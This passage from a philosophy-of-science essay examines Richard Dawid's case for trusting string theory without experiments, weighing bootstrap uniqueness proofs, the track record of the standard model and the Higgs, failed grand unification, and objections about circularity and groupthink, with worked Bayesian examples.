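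$$\text{strength}=\frac{(l_P/d)^2}{1+(l_P/d)^2/g_*}$$

At ordinary distances this is almost the same as the usual $(l_P/d)^2$, but as $d$ approaches zero it approaches the fixed number $g_*$. Approximate calculations suggest that such a number exists, though nobody has proved it. In 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used the idea to predict that the Higgs boson would have a mass of about 126 GeV. Three years later the LHC found it at about 125 GeV. The prediction relied on the assumption that no new particles affect the calculation below the Planck energy, and on a further assumption about the effect of gravity. Its success is therefore suggestive rather than decisive, but string theory has had no comparable success.

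Dawid replies, as string theorists do, that these approaches have a narrower goal, because they are not meant to unify gravity with the other forces. If a theory must have that goal to count as an alternative, then string theory has no serious alternatives and $F$ is true.

This is a fair description of what the theories attempt, but Hartmann notes that supporters of loop quantum gravity set different requirements from string theorists, and that the argument can convince only people who agree on them. The stricter requirement also makes it less likely that a theory of the required kind is right, even as it makes it easier to say that there are no alternatives. Nature might not unify gravity with the other forces, in which case a more modest theory could be right and every unified theory wrong. Suppose there is only an even chance that the right theory is a unified one, and that the earlier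 example describes what happens if it is. All the probabilities of $T$ are then halved. Even in the favourable case, where scientists have only a 10 per cent chance of missing every rival, the failed search raises the theory's probability from 0.09 to 0.26, instead of from 0.18 to 0.52.

### Deriving string theory's formulas

Physicists also have a more systematic way to find out whether string theory has rivals, called the bootstrap. They start with all the formulas that might describe how particles scatter off one another, and eliminate those that violate some chosen principles. The method is more than half a century old, but physicists have recently returned to it and made progress.

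A scattering amplitude $A(s,t)$ is a formula from which physicists calculate how likely a collision is to turn out in a given way. Here $s$ is the square of the total energy and $t$ measures how much momentum the particles exchange. Veneziano's formula of 1968 is, in suitable units,

$$A(s,t)=\frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. *From Hadrons to Gravitons via Strings* (2024) recalls that this formula and a similar one by Miguel Virasoro were "guessed without a theory". They later turned out to describe, to a first approximation, the scattering of open strings, which have two ends, and closed strings, which form loops. The closed-string formula, now called the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude, is the one that covers gravitons.

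For most values of $t$, Veneziano's amplitude becomes infinite at $s=0,1,2$ and so on for ever. Each of these points corresponds to a possible mass for the particles that the collision can produce. But at $t=-1$ the formula reduces to $-1/s$, so only the lowest mass contributes. At $t=-2$ only the lowest two do:

$$A(s,-2)=-\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, assumed this cancellation without specifying the masses or the values of $t$ at which it happens. They also required that exchanging $s$ and $t$ leave the amplitude unchanged, that particles at each mass have only finitely many spins, and that the amplitude vanish at high energy for some values of $t$. Up to the $n$th mass, these conditions give roughly $n^2$ equations for $3n$ unknowns, so it is surprising that they have any solutions.

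The solutions form a family with three adjustable numbers. The rule that probabilities cannot be negative then forces the squares of the masses to be evenly spaced, as they are in string theory. If the amplitude must also fall off faster than any power of the energy, only Veneziano's formula is left. However, Cheung and colleagues tried a weaker form of the cancellation assumption and found hints of further solutions, which may or may not survive closer study.

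In *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (Cheung, Hillman and Remmen 2024), the same physicists studied closed strings. With a stronger cancellation assumption they obtained a family of formulas with two adjustable numbers, and the requirement of rapid fall-off again selected the string formula. The other formulas are poor candidates for a theory of gravity, since in general their high-energy behaviour is no better than general relativity's.

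Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, did not need the cancellation assumption. They first proved that in any amplitude of this general type, the contributions of very heavy particles must vanish at certain values of $t$. They then assumed that the amplitude falls off faster than any power of the energy, and that the contributions at every mass vanish only where consistency requires it. Both string formulas follow. Cheung and colleagues admit that extra zeros would not make an amplitude inconsistent, so the second assumption selects the simplest consistent formula, which need not be the one that describes nature.

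The history of this work also gives Stanford some support. An earlier argument for the uniqueness of Veneziano's formula relied on a pattern of zeros. Physicists had conjectured that this pattern was universal, but they later found that it often fails. In *Stringy Dynamics from an Amplitudes Bootstrap* (2023), Cheung and Remmen derived a generalisation of the formula with infinitely many adjustable numbers. These alternatives are formulas, not complete theories, but they show how many possibilities a systematic search can turn up.

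### Uniqueness from supersymmetry

Some newer results depend less openly on the special properties of strings. Wan and Zhou (2026), in *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude*, still include what they call "stringy" input among their assumptions. Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, instead start from a theory of particles like gluons, the carriers of the strong force, with as much supersymmetry as possible and no gravity. They ask what corrections unknown heavy particles could make to this theory.

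Ordinarily one could choose the size of each correction freely. Elvang and colleagues found that supersymmetry connects them, provided that certain collisions involving six particles have a mirror symmetry. If $g$ is the strength of the basic force, $a$ the first correction and $b$ one of the corrections two steps further on, then

$$g^2b=\tfrac{2}{5}a^2$$

Veneziano's formula gives $a=g^2\pi^2/6$ and $b=g^2\pi^4/90$, which satisfy this relation exactly. When Elvang and colleagues added standard conditions on probabilities and high-energy behaviour, their numerical limits narrowed towards the string values. But these relations disappear without the mirror symmetry, and they name a supersymmetric theory without strings that lacks this symmetry.

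In October 2026, Huang, Wan and colleagues, in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, proved that relations of this kind hold to every order and found similar ones for gravity. Without gravity, and with some further conditions on high-energy behaviour, Veneziano's formula is the only solution. With gravity, a rival survives:

$$A=\frac{\kappa^2}{stu}+\frac{2\kappa^2}{(M^2-s)(M^2-t)(M^2-u)}$$

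Here $u=-s-t$, $\kappa$ sets the strength of gravity and $M$ is the mass of the only heavy particles in the formula. There would have to be heavy particles of every even spin, without limit. Huang and colleagues could exclude the rival only by assuming that the lightest heavy particles have finitely many spins.

Physicists have a good reason for that assumption. A particle state with infinitely many spins would be infinitely extended, so it would violate locality, the principle that things interact only where they are. But whether locality holds exactly in quantum gravity is one of the questions a theory of quantum gravity ought to answer.

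### Unique under which assumptions?

Unlike a failed search, a uniqueness proof also covers alternatives nobody has thought of, so Stanford's objection applies only to the proof's assumptions. Some of these assumptions exclude known rivals. Cheung and colleagues state that a quantum theory of point particles cannot produce the rapid fall-off they require, which seems to rule out asymptotic safety from the start. Huang and colleagues assume maximal supersymmetry, which nobody has observed in nature. All these results also concern first approximations to collisions of a few particles, and a formula for such collisions is not yet a complete theory.

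Even a perfect proof that the string formula is the only one satisfying a set of assumptions wouldn't determine how probable string theory's predictions are. Let $A$ be the claim that gravitons in nature satisfy those assumptions, and $S$ the claim that they scatter as string theory predicts, at least to a first approximation. Given the proof, $A$ and $S$ are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they must have the same probability. Suppose a physicist gave $A$ a probability of 40 per cent and $S$ only 10 per cent before seeing the proof. The physicist has to change at least one of these numbers, but the proof doesn't determine which. The physicist could raise $S$ to 40 per cent, or decide that the assumptions were less plausible than they had seemed and lower $A$ to 10 per cent.

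## Can past successes in particle physics vouch for an untested theory?

How much a failed search for rivals tells us depends on how likely it was beforehand that rivals were scarce. Dawid thinks the history of particle physics can help settle that. In his meta-inductive argument, we identify the field's earlier theories that had no known rivals after a serious search and that unified more than one kind of phenomenon, and find out how often they succeeded when experimenters tested them. We then expect a new theory with the same two features to succeed about as often. Huggett names these as the features Dawid relies on, and elsewhere Dawid describes the second as explaining more than physicists had built the theory to explain.

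This step makes Dawid's whole scheme depend on experiment. Physicists could fail to find rival theories, or stumble on unexpected explanations, even in a field where nobody had ever tested anything. Dawid accepts that non-empirical support becomes significant only if experiments have confirmed something elsewhere in the field. He compares such support to the testimony of a reliable witness, which we believe about things we haven't seen, though the best check is still to go and look. If one kind of non-empirical argument had been right every time for many generations, he says, ignoring it would be as irrational as refusing to step onto bridges. By the same reasoning, nobody should rely on a kind of argument that has often been wrong.

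### The record of the standard model

Dawid's main evidence is the standard model. In Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, he says physicists first regarded it as the only available solution to a technical problem. They wanted a theory that did not give infinite answers for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Gauge symmetry solved the problem, and according to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* it also turned out to explain which kinds of elementary particle exist.

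The theory then made a series of correct predictions. It required a weak process in which the colliding particles exchange no electric charge, and experimenters at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, saw it in 1973. Physicists found the charm quark in 1974, four years after theorists had argued that it was needed. They found the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, at CERN in 1983, the top quark at Fermilab, near Chicago, in 1995, and the Higgs boson at the LHC in 2012.

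It is not obvious how many successes this makes. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends estimates of this kind in the debate over scientific realism. If we know nothing special about a new theory, we can treat it as a random pick from its field, so that its chance of success equals our best estimate of the field's success rate. Suppose that we start by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ tests, the estimate is

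$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The estimate is 6/7, or 86 per cent, if the predictions above count as five tests, and 2/3, or 67 per cent, if the standard model counts as one theory that passed. The first figure is certainly too high, because the five predictions all relied on the same gauge theory and each success made the others more likely.

### What physicists trusted before 2012

The Higgs boson is Dawid's best case, because physicists trusted the idea behind it for decades before they could test it directly. Gauge symmetry seems to forbid the W and Z bosons from having mass, yet they are heavy. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others found a way round this by proposing a field that fills all of space and has a nonzero value even in a vacuum. The equations keep their symmetry, but particles that interact with the field behave as though they had mass, and the more strongly they interact, the heavier they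 are. A ripple in the field would be a new particle without spin, the Higgs boson.

Physicists devised the Higgs mechanism to give mass to the carriers of forces, and Steven Weinberg showed in 1967 that it could also give mass to the electron. This was an unexpected explanation of the kind Dawid values, although the theory does not predict the masses.

*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* presents Dawid's account of the physicists' confidence as a chain of requirements. They needed quantum field theory to describe fast subatomic particles. To calculate with it, they needed a renormalisable theory, in which a few measured quantities could absorb all the infinities. Renormalisable theories of these forces had to have gauge symmetry. Gauge symmetry was compatible with heavy particles only if something like the Higgs mechanism was at work. Experiments had strongly supported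 every link except the last, and nobody knew of another satisfactory way to reconcile gauge symmetry with heavy particles.

Wells (2016), in *The theoretical physics ecosystem behind the discovery of the Higgs boson*, finds the reasoning that led to the Higgs boson weaker than it looked at the time. Physicists could have put the particle masses into the theory by hand, as Sheldon Glashow did in 1961. This would have made the theory non-renormalisable, but from the 1970s onwards physicists realised that a theory meant only for low energies doesn't have to be renormalisable. They were right about the Higgs boson partly because they had insisted on renormalisability, a requirement they later relaxed.

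They also had an argument that did not depend on the Higgs mechanism. Without a Higgs boson or something else to do its job, W and Z bosons would scatter off one another more and more strongly as their energy $E$ increased. For the combination of bosons that gives the tightest limit, the strength is

$$a = \frac{E^2}{16\pi v^2}$$

where $v=246$ GeV is a number that experimenters had already determined from the weak force. Probabilities add up correctly only if $a$ is no more than 1/2, which fails above $E=\sqrt{8\pi}\,v$, or about 1,230 GeV. Something new therefore had to appear within roughly the LHC's reach. *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015) calls an argument like this a "No-Lose Theorem", because established facts guarantee a discovery to anyone who can reach the necessary energy. There had been similar guarantees before the discoveries of the W boson and the top quark.

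Under the guarantee, the new thing did not have to be a Higgs boson. A working group in *From the LHC to Future Colliders* (2009) planned for the possibility that early LHC data would contain no sign of one. In that case, either the particle had unusual properties that hid it, or there was no fundamental Higgs boson and unknown forces filled its role.

Many experts expected something of the second kind. Wells reports that nearly all experts accepted the Higgs *mechanism*, but that many considered an elementary Higgs *boson* simplistic. In a superconductor, for example, a similar field describes pairs of electrons rather than a new ingredient of nature. Howard Georgi, who had worked with Glashow on unifying the forces, published an essay in 1997 called "Why I would be very sad if a Higgs boson were discovered".

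Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, asked physicists about their expectations in autumn 2011 and again a year later. In the first survey, physicists were rather undecided about whether the standard model's Higgs boson would be found, even though only a narrow range of masses was left. An earlier CERN collider would have found it if it were lighter than 114.4 GeV, and precise measurements of other particles suggested that it had to be lighter than 157 GeV. Physicists knew of several alternatives, some with five Higgs bosons instead of one and others with a Higgs boson made of smaller parts.

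In December 2011 both of the LHC's main detectors recorded a small excess of events near 126 GeV. By July 2012 each had a signal of five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery. Later measurements of how the particle decays have agreed with the simplest model, which many experts had doubted.

The general mechanism succeeded, as Dawid says, but physicists had not placed the same trust in any one model of it. This makes the Higgs a weaker precedent for string theory than it seems. Calculations of gravity's strength at short distances suggest that something new must happen near the Planck length, much as the scattering calculation suggested that something new must appear at energies the LHC could reach, but they don't show that it involves strings. Someone who trusts string theory in particular is more like a physicist who was confident in 2011 about one specific way of giving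 particles mass.

### How much a good record could help

In the earlier example, a theory had a 10 per cent chance of having no alternatives, and scientists had a 10 per cent chance of missing all the rivals if there were many. A failed search then raised the theory's probability to 0.52. Now suppose that a good record first raises the chance of there being no alternatives from 0.1 to 0.5. After the same failed search,

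$$P(T|F)=\frac{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1\times0.1}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.83$$

In this example, a single past success could provide all of that help. A theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate if it has no alternatives and a 10 per cent chance if it has many, so a success is nine times as likely in the first case. If we were sure that string theory and the successful theory either both had no alternatives or both had many, the one success would raise the odds that string theory has none from 1:9 to even.

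We are not sure that string theory belongs to the same class as the earlier theories, so let $r$ be the probability that it does. If it does not, their record is not evidence about whether it has alternatives, and the probability that it has none stays at 0.1. Alternatives may also be harder to find outside the familiar class. In the last column of the table, we assume that scientists would then have a 90 per cent chance of missing them all.

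| Chance of same class, $r$ | $T$ if rivals are equally easy to find in either class | $T$ if they are much harder to find outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The last column drops steeply partly because the failed search is also evidence that string theory belongs to the harder class. If $r$ starts at 0.5, the failure lowers it to 0.38.

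### Is string theory the same kind of theory?

According to Nyström, anyone who refuses to treat a new theory as a random pick has to say how it differs from the earlier ones and why the difference matters. For string theory this isn't difficult. Dawid acknowledges that it is harder and less complete than the standard model, and it is also much further from the data. All the particles in the standard model's list of successes have masses below 200 GeV, while string theory's distinctive effects may lie near $10^{19}$ GeV. Huggett adds that string theorists now use ideas such as holography that go well beyond traditional particle physics methods, so it is unclear whether they still belong to the tradition whose record they cite.

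An inference can be sound even when it reaches far beyond the data. Physicists first tested general relativity within the solar system, then extended it by more than 15 powers of ten to describe the whole universe. In 1930 Arthur Eddington showed that Einstein's model of a static universe was unstable, and Einstein gave it up, saying that this was reason enough even without the astronomers' observations. Physicists also spent decades looking for gravitational waves, despite finding little at first, because the theory clearly implied them. But they were extending a theory that had already passed tests. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* argues that a record of past successes is most convincing as support for a new claim when tested theories would be inconsistent, or would contradict known facts, without that claim. The Higgs mechanism comes close to meeting that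 standard, but string theory does not, because the standard model works without strings at every energy tested so far.

Even if past successes are a good guide, physicists can disagree about what they show. In *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, Hetzroni compares this problem to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green and we examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and we don't. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead us to expect different colours in emeralds first examined after that date. Past theories also fit many descriptions. Some physicists describe them as successes for symmetry and unification, which favours string theory. Others describe general relativity as a success for letting the theory determine the structure of space and time instead of assuming it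 at the start, which favours other approaches, such as loop quantum gravity.

Hetzroni argues that a shared mathematical formalism isn't enough to put two theories in the same class. For example, physicists have often tried to build a theory of gravity with the gauge methods that worked for the other forces. In 1956 Ryoyu Utiyama applied them to one group of symmetries and obtained general relativity. Five years later Tom Kibble applied them to a larger group and obtained a different theory, in which spacetime can twist as well as curve. The difference is too small to detect at present, and the instruction to repeat what worked before was too imprecise to choose between the two theories. Hetzroni thinks a method deserves trust when we can say how it used evidence, or a plausible fact about nature, to get its earlier results.

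The principle of naturalness says, roughly, that a theory should not need very large quantities to cancel almost exactly. The Higgs boson seems to violate it, since quantum corrections to the square of its mass could be more than $10^{30}$ times as large as the measured value. Mättig and Stöltzner call naturalness arguably the most influential guide to physics beyond the standard model in recent decades. It led many physicists to expect new phenomena at around 1,000 GeV, but the LHC has found none, not even the supersymmetric particles that were the most popular candidates. Yet similar reasoning had helped Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimate the mass of the charm quark before its discovery. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) concludes that such successes support ideas about symmetry and about the independence of physics at different scales, but give little support to the numerical measures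 of fine-tuning. On this account, the physicists who expected new phenomena went wrong by relying on those measures.

### The proton that did not decay

Grand unification challenges the record more directly. Georgi and Glashow's 1974 theory unites the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces under a single larger symmetry. It neatly explains why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's. It also allows quarks to turn into lighter particles that are not quarks, so protons should eventually decay.

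The simplest version gave the proton an average lifetime of around $10^{30}$ years, within a factor of ten or so. That is far longer than the age of the universe, but experimenters can watch many protons at once. A tonne of water contains about $3.3\times10^{29}$ of them, so 3,300 tonnes contain about $10^{33}$. If the lifetime were $10^{30}$ years, around a thousand of these would decay every year, and even at $10^{31}$ years about a hundred would. In the early 1980s physicists began watching roughly that much water in a salt mine near Cleveland, and they found no convincing decays. The larger Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the minimum lifetime for the decay that the theory favours to more than $10^{34}$ years.

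Dawid could leave this theory out of the class because it had known rivals from the beginning, with other physicists already proposing different ways to unify the forces in 1974. But if the class consists of attempts to unify forces by extending the methods of the standard model, grand unification belongs in it as clearly as string theory does. Adding one failure to five successes lowers the estimated success rate from 86 to 75 per cent. If the standard model counts as a single success, the rate falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

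Supporters of unification can also correctly say that only the simplest version failed, since others predict longer proton lifetimes. This resembles Dawid's point that physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism and not a particular model. But we have to count successes and failures by the same rule. If every success counts for the general idea and every failure counts only against a particular version, the record will look good whatever happens.

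### Einstein as a precedent

van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, doubts that the history fits Dawid's pattern so neatly. General relativity would presumably be one of the theories that physicists endorsed for lack of alternatives before experiments supported them. But van Dongen agrees with Brush that Einstein used Mercury's orbit while he was still developing the theory, and adds that other theories of gravity were in circulation at the time.

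Einstein spent many years of his later career on a failed search for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, mostly without using experimental results or making testable predictions. In 1933 he announced that the simplest equations of a certain kind explained why there are two sorts of particle, electrons and protons, with opposite charges and different masses, but the result proved spurious. He defended the project by pointing to general relativity, and told his collaborator Walther Mayer to look for the most natural mathematical structures without worrying too much about the physics at first, because this had worked for gravity. According to van Dongen, he was exaggerating how much mathematics had contributed to his earlier success. Einstein was making a meta-inductive argument from a single case, and he seems to have misjudged why general relativity had succeeded even though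 he knew that case better than anyone.

Van Dongen also suggests that competition for centralised funding encourages physicists to agree and pushes dissenting approaches to the margins until there seems to be "no alternative". If so, having no known rivals might mean something different today from what it meant in the 1960s, and theories that meet Dawid's criteria on paper might not form a single class. Van Dongen thinks the three arguments capture some of the reasoning behind trust in string theory, but he objects that physicists choose theories more as people weigh moral values than by following a formula.

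### Does the argument count the same evidence twice?

Another critic, the philosopher Cristin Chall, thinks the meta-inductive argument adds no support for a theory. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* summarises her objection. Any successor to the standard model has to reproduce its successful predictions, so ordinary testing already gives the successor credit for them. Using them again as a track record would count them twice. If correct, this objection would be serious for Dawid, who believes that string theory needs all three of his arguments.

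Dawid replies that the track record is a different piece of evidence from the mass of the W boson. The standard model and its successors have to get that mass right, but neither the standard model nor string theory predicts that when physicists had found only one acceptable theory, it would turn out to be a good one.

We can see that he is right by imagining two histories that end with the same measurements and the same standard model. In one, physicists settle on the theory early and it passes test after test. In the other, they try 20 theories that fail, then adjust the twenty-first to fit everything. The ordinary evidence for string theory would be the same in both, but only the first history would give us a reason to trust physicists' choices before experimenters test them. So the argument adds something to the ordinary evidence, but Chall's objection limits what Dawid can include in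 it. He can use the fact that physicists chose well, but he can't also count each successful measurement as further support for string theory.

### A census of past theories

A systematic survey of past theories would be better evidence than a handful of famous cases. Someone would have to list the theories that particle physicists proposed over some period, including the forgotten ones, and decide in advance what counts as a separate theory. They would then need to establish, as of just before each theory's decisive test, how hard physicists had looked for rivals, whether they had found any, and what the theory had unexpectedly explained. Ideally, the people who classified the theories would not know how the tests came out. The last step would be to compare the success rate of theories that met Dawid's criteria with that of theories that did not.

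Nobody seems to have counted how often comparable theories in particle physics have succeeded. Nyström quotes P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, who think it is impossible to count, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists considered. Dawid and Hartmann reply that an argument from frequencies doesn't require an actual count, just as scientists can reason in a Bayesian way without writing down exact probabilities. That reply may be enough when nearly everyone agrees that the success rate is high, but it is less helpful here because people disagree about both the rate and which theories to include.

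A smaller, easier project would be to survey physicists about what they expect before major experiments, as Mättig and Stöltzner did before the Higgs discovery. Hindsight could not change the answers. Over time, these surveys would show how often physicists are right about untested theories, and whether they are right more often when they know of no rival theories.

Even a complete census might contain few theories that qualify. Suppose it found ten, and eight had succeeded. If we again start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, the best estimate of the true rate would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that it lay between 48 and 94 per cent. None of the ten would have made its main predictions at energies near the Planck scale.

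## Is the reasoning circular?

Dawid's scheme relies on the judgement of physicists at every stage. Physicists decide what a good theory has to do, whether anyone has found a rival, and which past theories make a fair comparison. Critics therefore suspect that Dawid uses physicists' confidence in a theory to justify that same confidence.

### The disputed step in the proof

According to van Basshuysen, the theorem about failed searches cannot convince anyone who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. He objects to the assumption that having more alternatives never makes a theory more likely to be adequate, and sometimes makes it less likely. His objection does not concern the prior probabilities.

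Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger defend this assumption by saying that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory, so they are more likely to have picked it if there are fewer to choose from. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists do not pick theories at random, and that in this case they had only one theory. He sees two ways to rescue the assumption. One is to treat the scientists' choice as evidence, but that is an argument from authority, which is already non-empirical. The other is to give every possible theory the same probability, but he finds it unreasonable to treat a theory that people developed for good reasons as no more probable than rivals that nobody has described.

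The theorem does not depend on the lottery picture, which is crude. Suppose that some theory meeting the field's requirements is adequate, and that the known theory has no alternatives. Then the known theory must be the adequate one, so $P(T|N=0)=1$. Anyone who thinks the number of alternatives makes no difference would have to be just as certain of the theory if it had a million rivals, which no empiricist would accept. Ordinary experiments also support a theory by eliminating its rivals, so an empiricist can hardly object to elimination as such.

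Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten rival theories each have a probability of 10 per cent, and a background idea is true if one of the first five is right and false otherwise. An observation then rules out the first theory, which lowers the probability of the background idea from 50 to about 44 per cent. He argues that this drop should count against the second to fifth theories, and calculates that each ends up slightly below 10 per cent despite having one rival fewer. But the background idea became less likely only because the first theory was ruled out, so treating the drop as further evidence counts the same observation twice. If the observation is counted once, the probability of each of the nine surviving theories rises to about 11 per cent.

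There is a better counterexample. Suppose a field's requirements are equally likely to be sound or too strict:

- If they are sound, three theories meet them, one of which is right, and physicists have found one of the three at random.
- If they are too strict, only one theory meets them, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being right.

Having no alternatives is now a bad sign, since $P(T|N=0)=0.1$ but $P(T|N=2)=\frac{1}{3}$. Before the search, the theory has a probability of about 0.22. If physicists would miss both rivals 10 per cent of the time, a failed search gives

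$$P(T|F)=\frac{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.1\times\frac{1}{3}}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.12$$

So appealing to the theorem is not circular for someone who already trusts the field's requirements, but it does not help anyone who suspects that those requirements exclude the right theory.

### Who decides what counts as a rival?

In *No alternative to proliferation*, Daniele Oriti, a quantum gravity physicist, raises the suspicion that the reasoning is circular. He argues that without experiments, physicists can be left with a single theory only by excluding the others by definition or by comparing them and dropping the less promising ones.

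It is easy to exclude rivals by definition, because one can keep adding requirements until only one theory is left. Someone might require a theory of quantum gravity to unify all the forces or meet a certain standard of mathematical rigour. Oriti does not accept unification as part of the definition. He points out that, under that definition, a theory could be complete in other respects, and even contain several strategies for unifying the forces, yet count as a failure because nobody had made unification its central aim.

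Comparing theories is not much more objective. A large research programme will usually have more results than a young one. Physicists could judge each by its results so far, by its rate of progress, or by its rate of progress relative to the money and people it has had, and these standards may favour different theories. Oriti thinks "no alternative has been found" usually means that nobody has found an equally well-developed alternative that meets every requirement. If so, the no alternatives argument only restates the result of earlier judgements, and we ought to examine those judgements.

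This is a fair description of how physicists reach the premise, but the premise may still have value, depending on when they adopted the requirement. If they added it because a known rival fails to meet it, they would have reported "no alternatives" whatever the search turned up, so the report is no evidence at all. If they adopted it beforehand, the search could have produced a rival that met it. String theorists did not invent the requirement of unification to exclude loop quantum gravity, which appeared in the late 1980s. Einstein was looking for a unified theory decades earlier, and in 1974 Georgi and Glashow proposed a theory uniting the three forces other than gravity.

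A requirement can be old and still have nothing to do with which theory is right. Dawid himself raises this objection elsewhere, when he and De Baerdemaeker reject a no alternatives argument for MOND, the rival to dark matter. They argue that meeting the conditions MOND's supporters impose is not a reason to expect a theory to be right. String theorists likewise need to show that achieving unification is such a reason. They can cite the theory that unified electromagnetism and the weak force, but the simplest grand unified theory failed its test. So the definition does not make the argument circular, but the argument can be no stronger than the case for unification.

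### Five string theories or one?

The claim that string theory has no alternatives also depends on what counts as a rival theory. There are five types of string theory in ten dimensions. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) explains that physicists define each type separately, by its own series of approximations, yet take all five to represent one theory whose fundamental equations nobody knows. They do so because of dualities, which are equivalences between descriptions that look quite different, such as mirror symmetry. If the dualities failed, the five types would be rivals of one another, and the claim would be false even without counting loop quantum gravity as an alternative.

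Physicists often assume a duality to calculate something and then cite the answer as a success. Whether this is circular depends on how they check the answer. When a quantity is too hard to calculate directly in one of the two descriptions that the duality relates, they can calculate it in the other and translate the result. If that is the only way to get the number, they have nothing to compare it with, and it supports neither the duality nor the theory.

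The curve count was different, because Ellingsrud and Strømme counted the cubics without using the mirror. Their answer could have contradicted the physicists', and at first it did. The eventual agreement directly supports the assumptions behind the physicists' calculation, which were the equivalence of the quintic and its mirror and the rule for strings that wrap a curve more than once. It supports string theory only to the extent that string theory gave people a reason to expect those assumptions to be true. The equivalence is between two quantum field theories on the surface that a string sweeps out, so it could be exact even if there were no strings in the world.

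The count also does not show that all five types are one theory. Mirror symmetry connects two of them, but connecting the rest also requires dualities between strongly and weakly interacting strings, which the count does not test. Physicists have many other checks in which two descriptions agree, and these are good reasons to believe in the dualities. But Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that reaching one result by several derivations is not enough for empirical confirmation. The derivations also need the right kind of indirect connection to something that evidence supports, and string theory lacks that connection.

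### Could group pressure produce the evidence?

A community under enough pressure to agree would find no alternatives to its theory even if there were plenty. Smolin calls this danger "groupthink", and Woit uses the same word in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*. Woit accepts that physicists need ways to judge ideas without experiments, and he thinks a modest form of the no alternatives argument is the best argument for string theory. But he wants rigorous protections against groupthink and wishful thinking, and finds none in Dawid's proposal.

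In her review of Dawid's book, Hossenfelder applies the charge to two of his three arguments. The claim that nobody has found an alternative describes how people behaved, and she sees no reason to assume that their behaviour was an objective assessment of the theory. She also expects that if theories earned credit for unexpected explanations, physicists would start claiming that they had been looking for something else.

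For string theory's main examples, we can dismiss that last worry from the publication dates alone. Veneziano was trying to describe hadrons in 1968, so he wasn't designing a theory to explain the entropy of black holes.

The charge about alternatives is harder to answer. Dawid replied in the comments under Hossenfelder's review that the arguments rest on observations of the research process. He granted that social pressures affect how well people use such observations, but said this does not make the observations sociological. If it did, experiments would be sociological too, since physicists also argue about data.

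He is right that a failed search is an event that could have turned out differently, but this doesn't answer Hossenfelder's objection, which is about why the search failed. Group pressure makes physicists more likely to miss rivals that exist, because it discourages people from looking and encourages experts to dismiss what others find. In the earlier example, a failed search raised a theory's probability from 0.18 to 0.52, assuming physicists had a 10 per cent chance of missing every rival. If there is an even chance that group pressure has raised this figure to 95 per cent, the same failed search raises the theory's probability only to 0.24.

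Dawid's better answer appeals to physicists' track record. If social pressure had often suppressed promising rivals, he wrote to Hossenfelder, the theories that physicists trusted would mostly have failed when experimenters tested them. Hossenfelder objects to this argument least, since history provides some evidence for it. But Woit notices that trusting particle physicists because of their past success conflicts with Dawid's starting point, that physics has changed because experiments have become so difficult. A community that gets experimental results every few years cannot stay wrong for long. Its record shows how well physicists judge theories when they get such results, but string theorists don't get them.

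*What Naturalness Measures* finds a related gap in Dawid's account, which reconstructs physicists' trust as a form of confirmation but doesn't explain how they came to have that trust or why they hold it so strongly. The same reconstruction could fit two communities even if one had reached its view by open argument and the other by hiring people who agreed.

Oriti worries that once a community accepts the claim that a theory has no alternatives, it has less reason to work on any, which tends to keep the claim true. In an extreme case he describes, the first explanation proposed for a new phenomenon briefly has no rivals, and it is usually the smallest change to the accepted theory. Counting the lack of rivals in its favour would only reward staying close to what people already believe. Dawid can answer the extreme case because his argument requires a long search for alternatives. But even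 a long search doesn't solve the first problem if most of the searchers were working on the favoured theory.

In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) argues that his approach is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes, not to suppress them. The theorem supports this, because a failed search for rivals is weak evidence if physicists would probably have missed them anyway. Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore want rival programmes to have good researchers and enough money. But this advice about future searches cannot show that physicists have searched well enough so far.

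### Do the three arguments hold one another up?

Cristin Chall thinks the meta-inductive argument adds nothing to ordinary testing. In *Doubts for Dawid's non-empirical theory assessment* (2018), she argues more broadly that because Dawid's three arguments depend on one another, the failure of one is enough to cast doubt on his whole account. Much of the support for this claim comes from Dawid's own concession that string theory needs all three.

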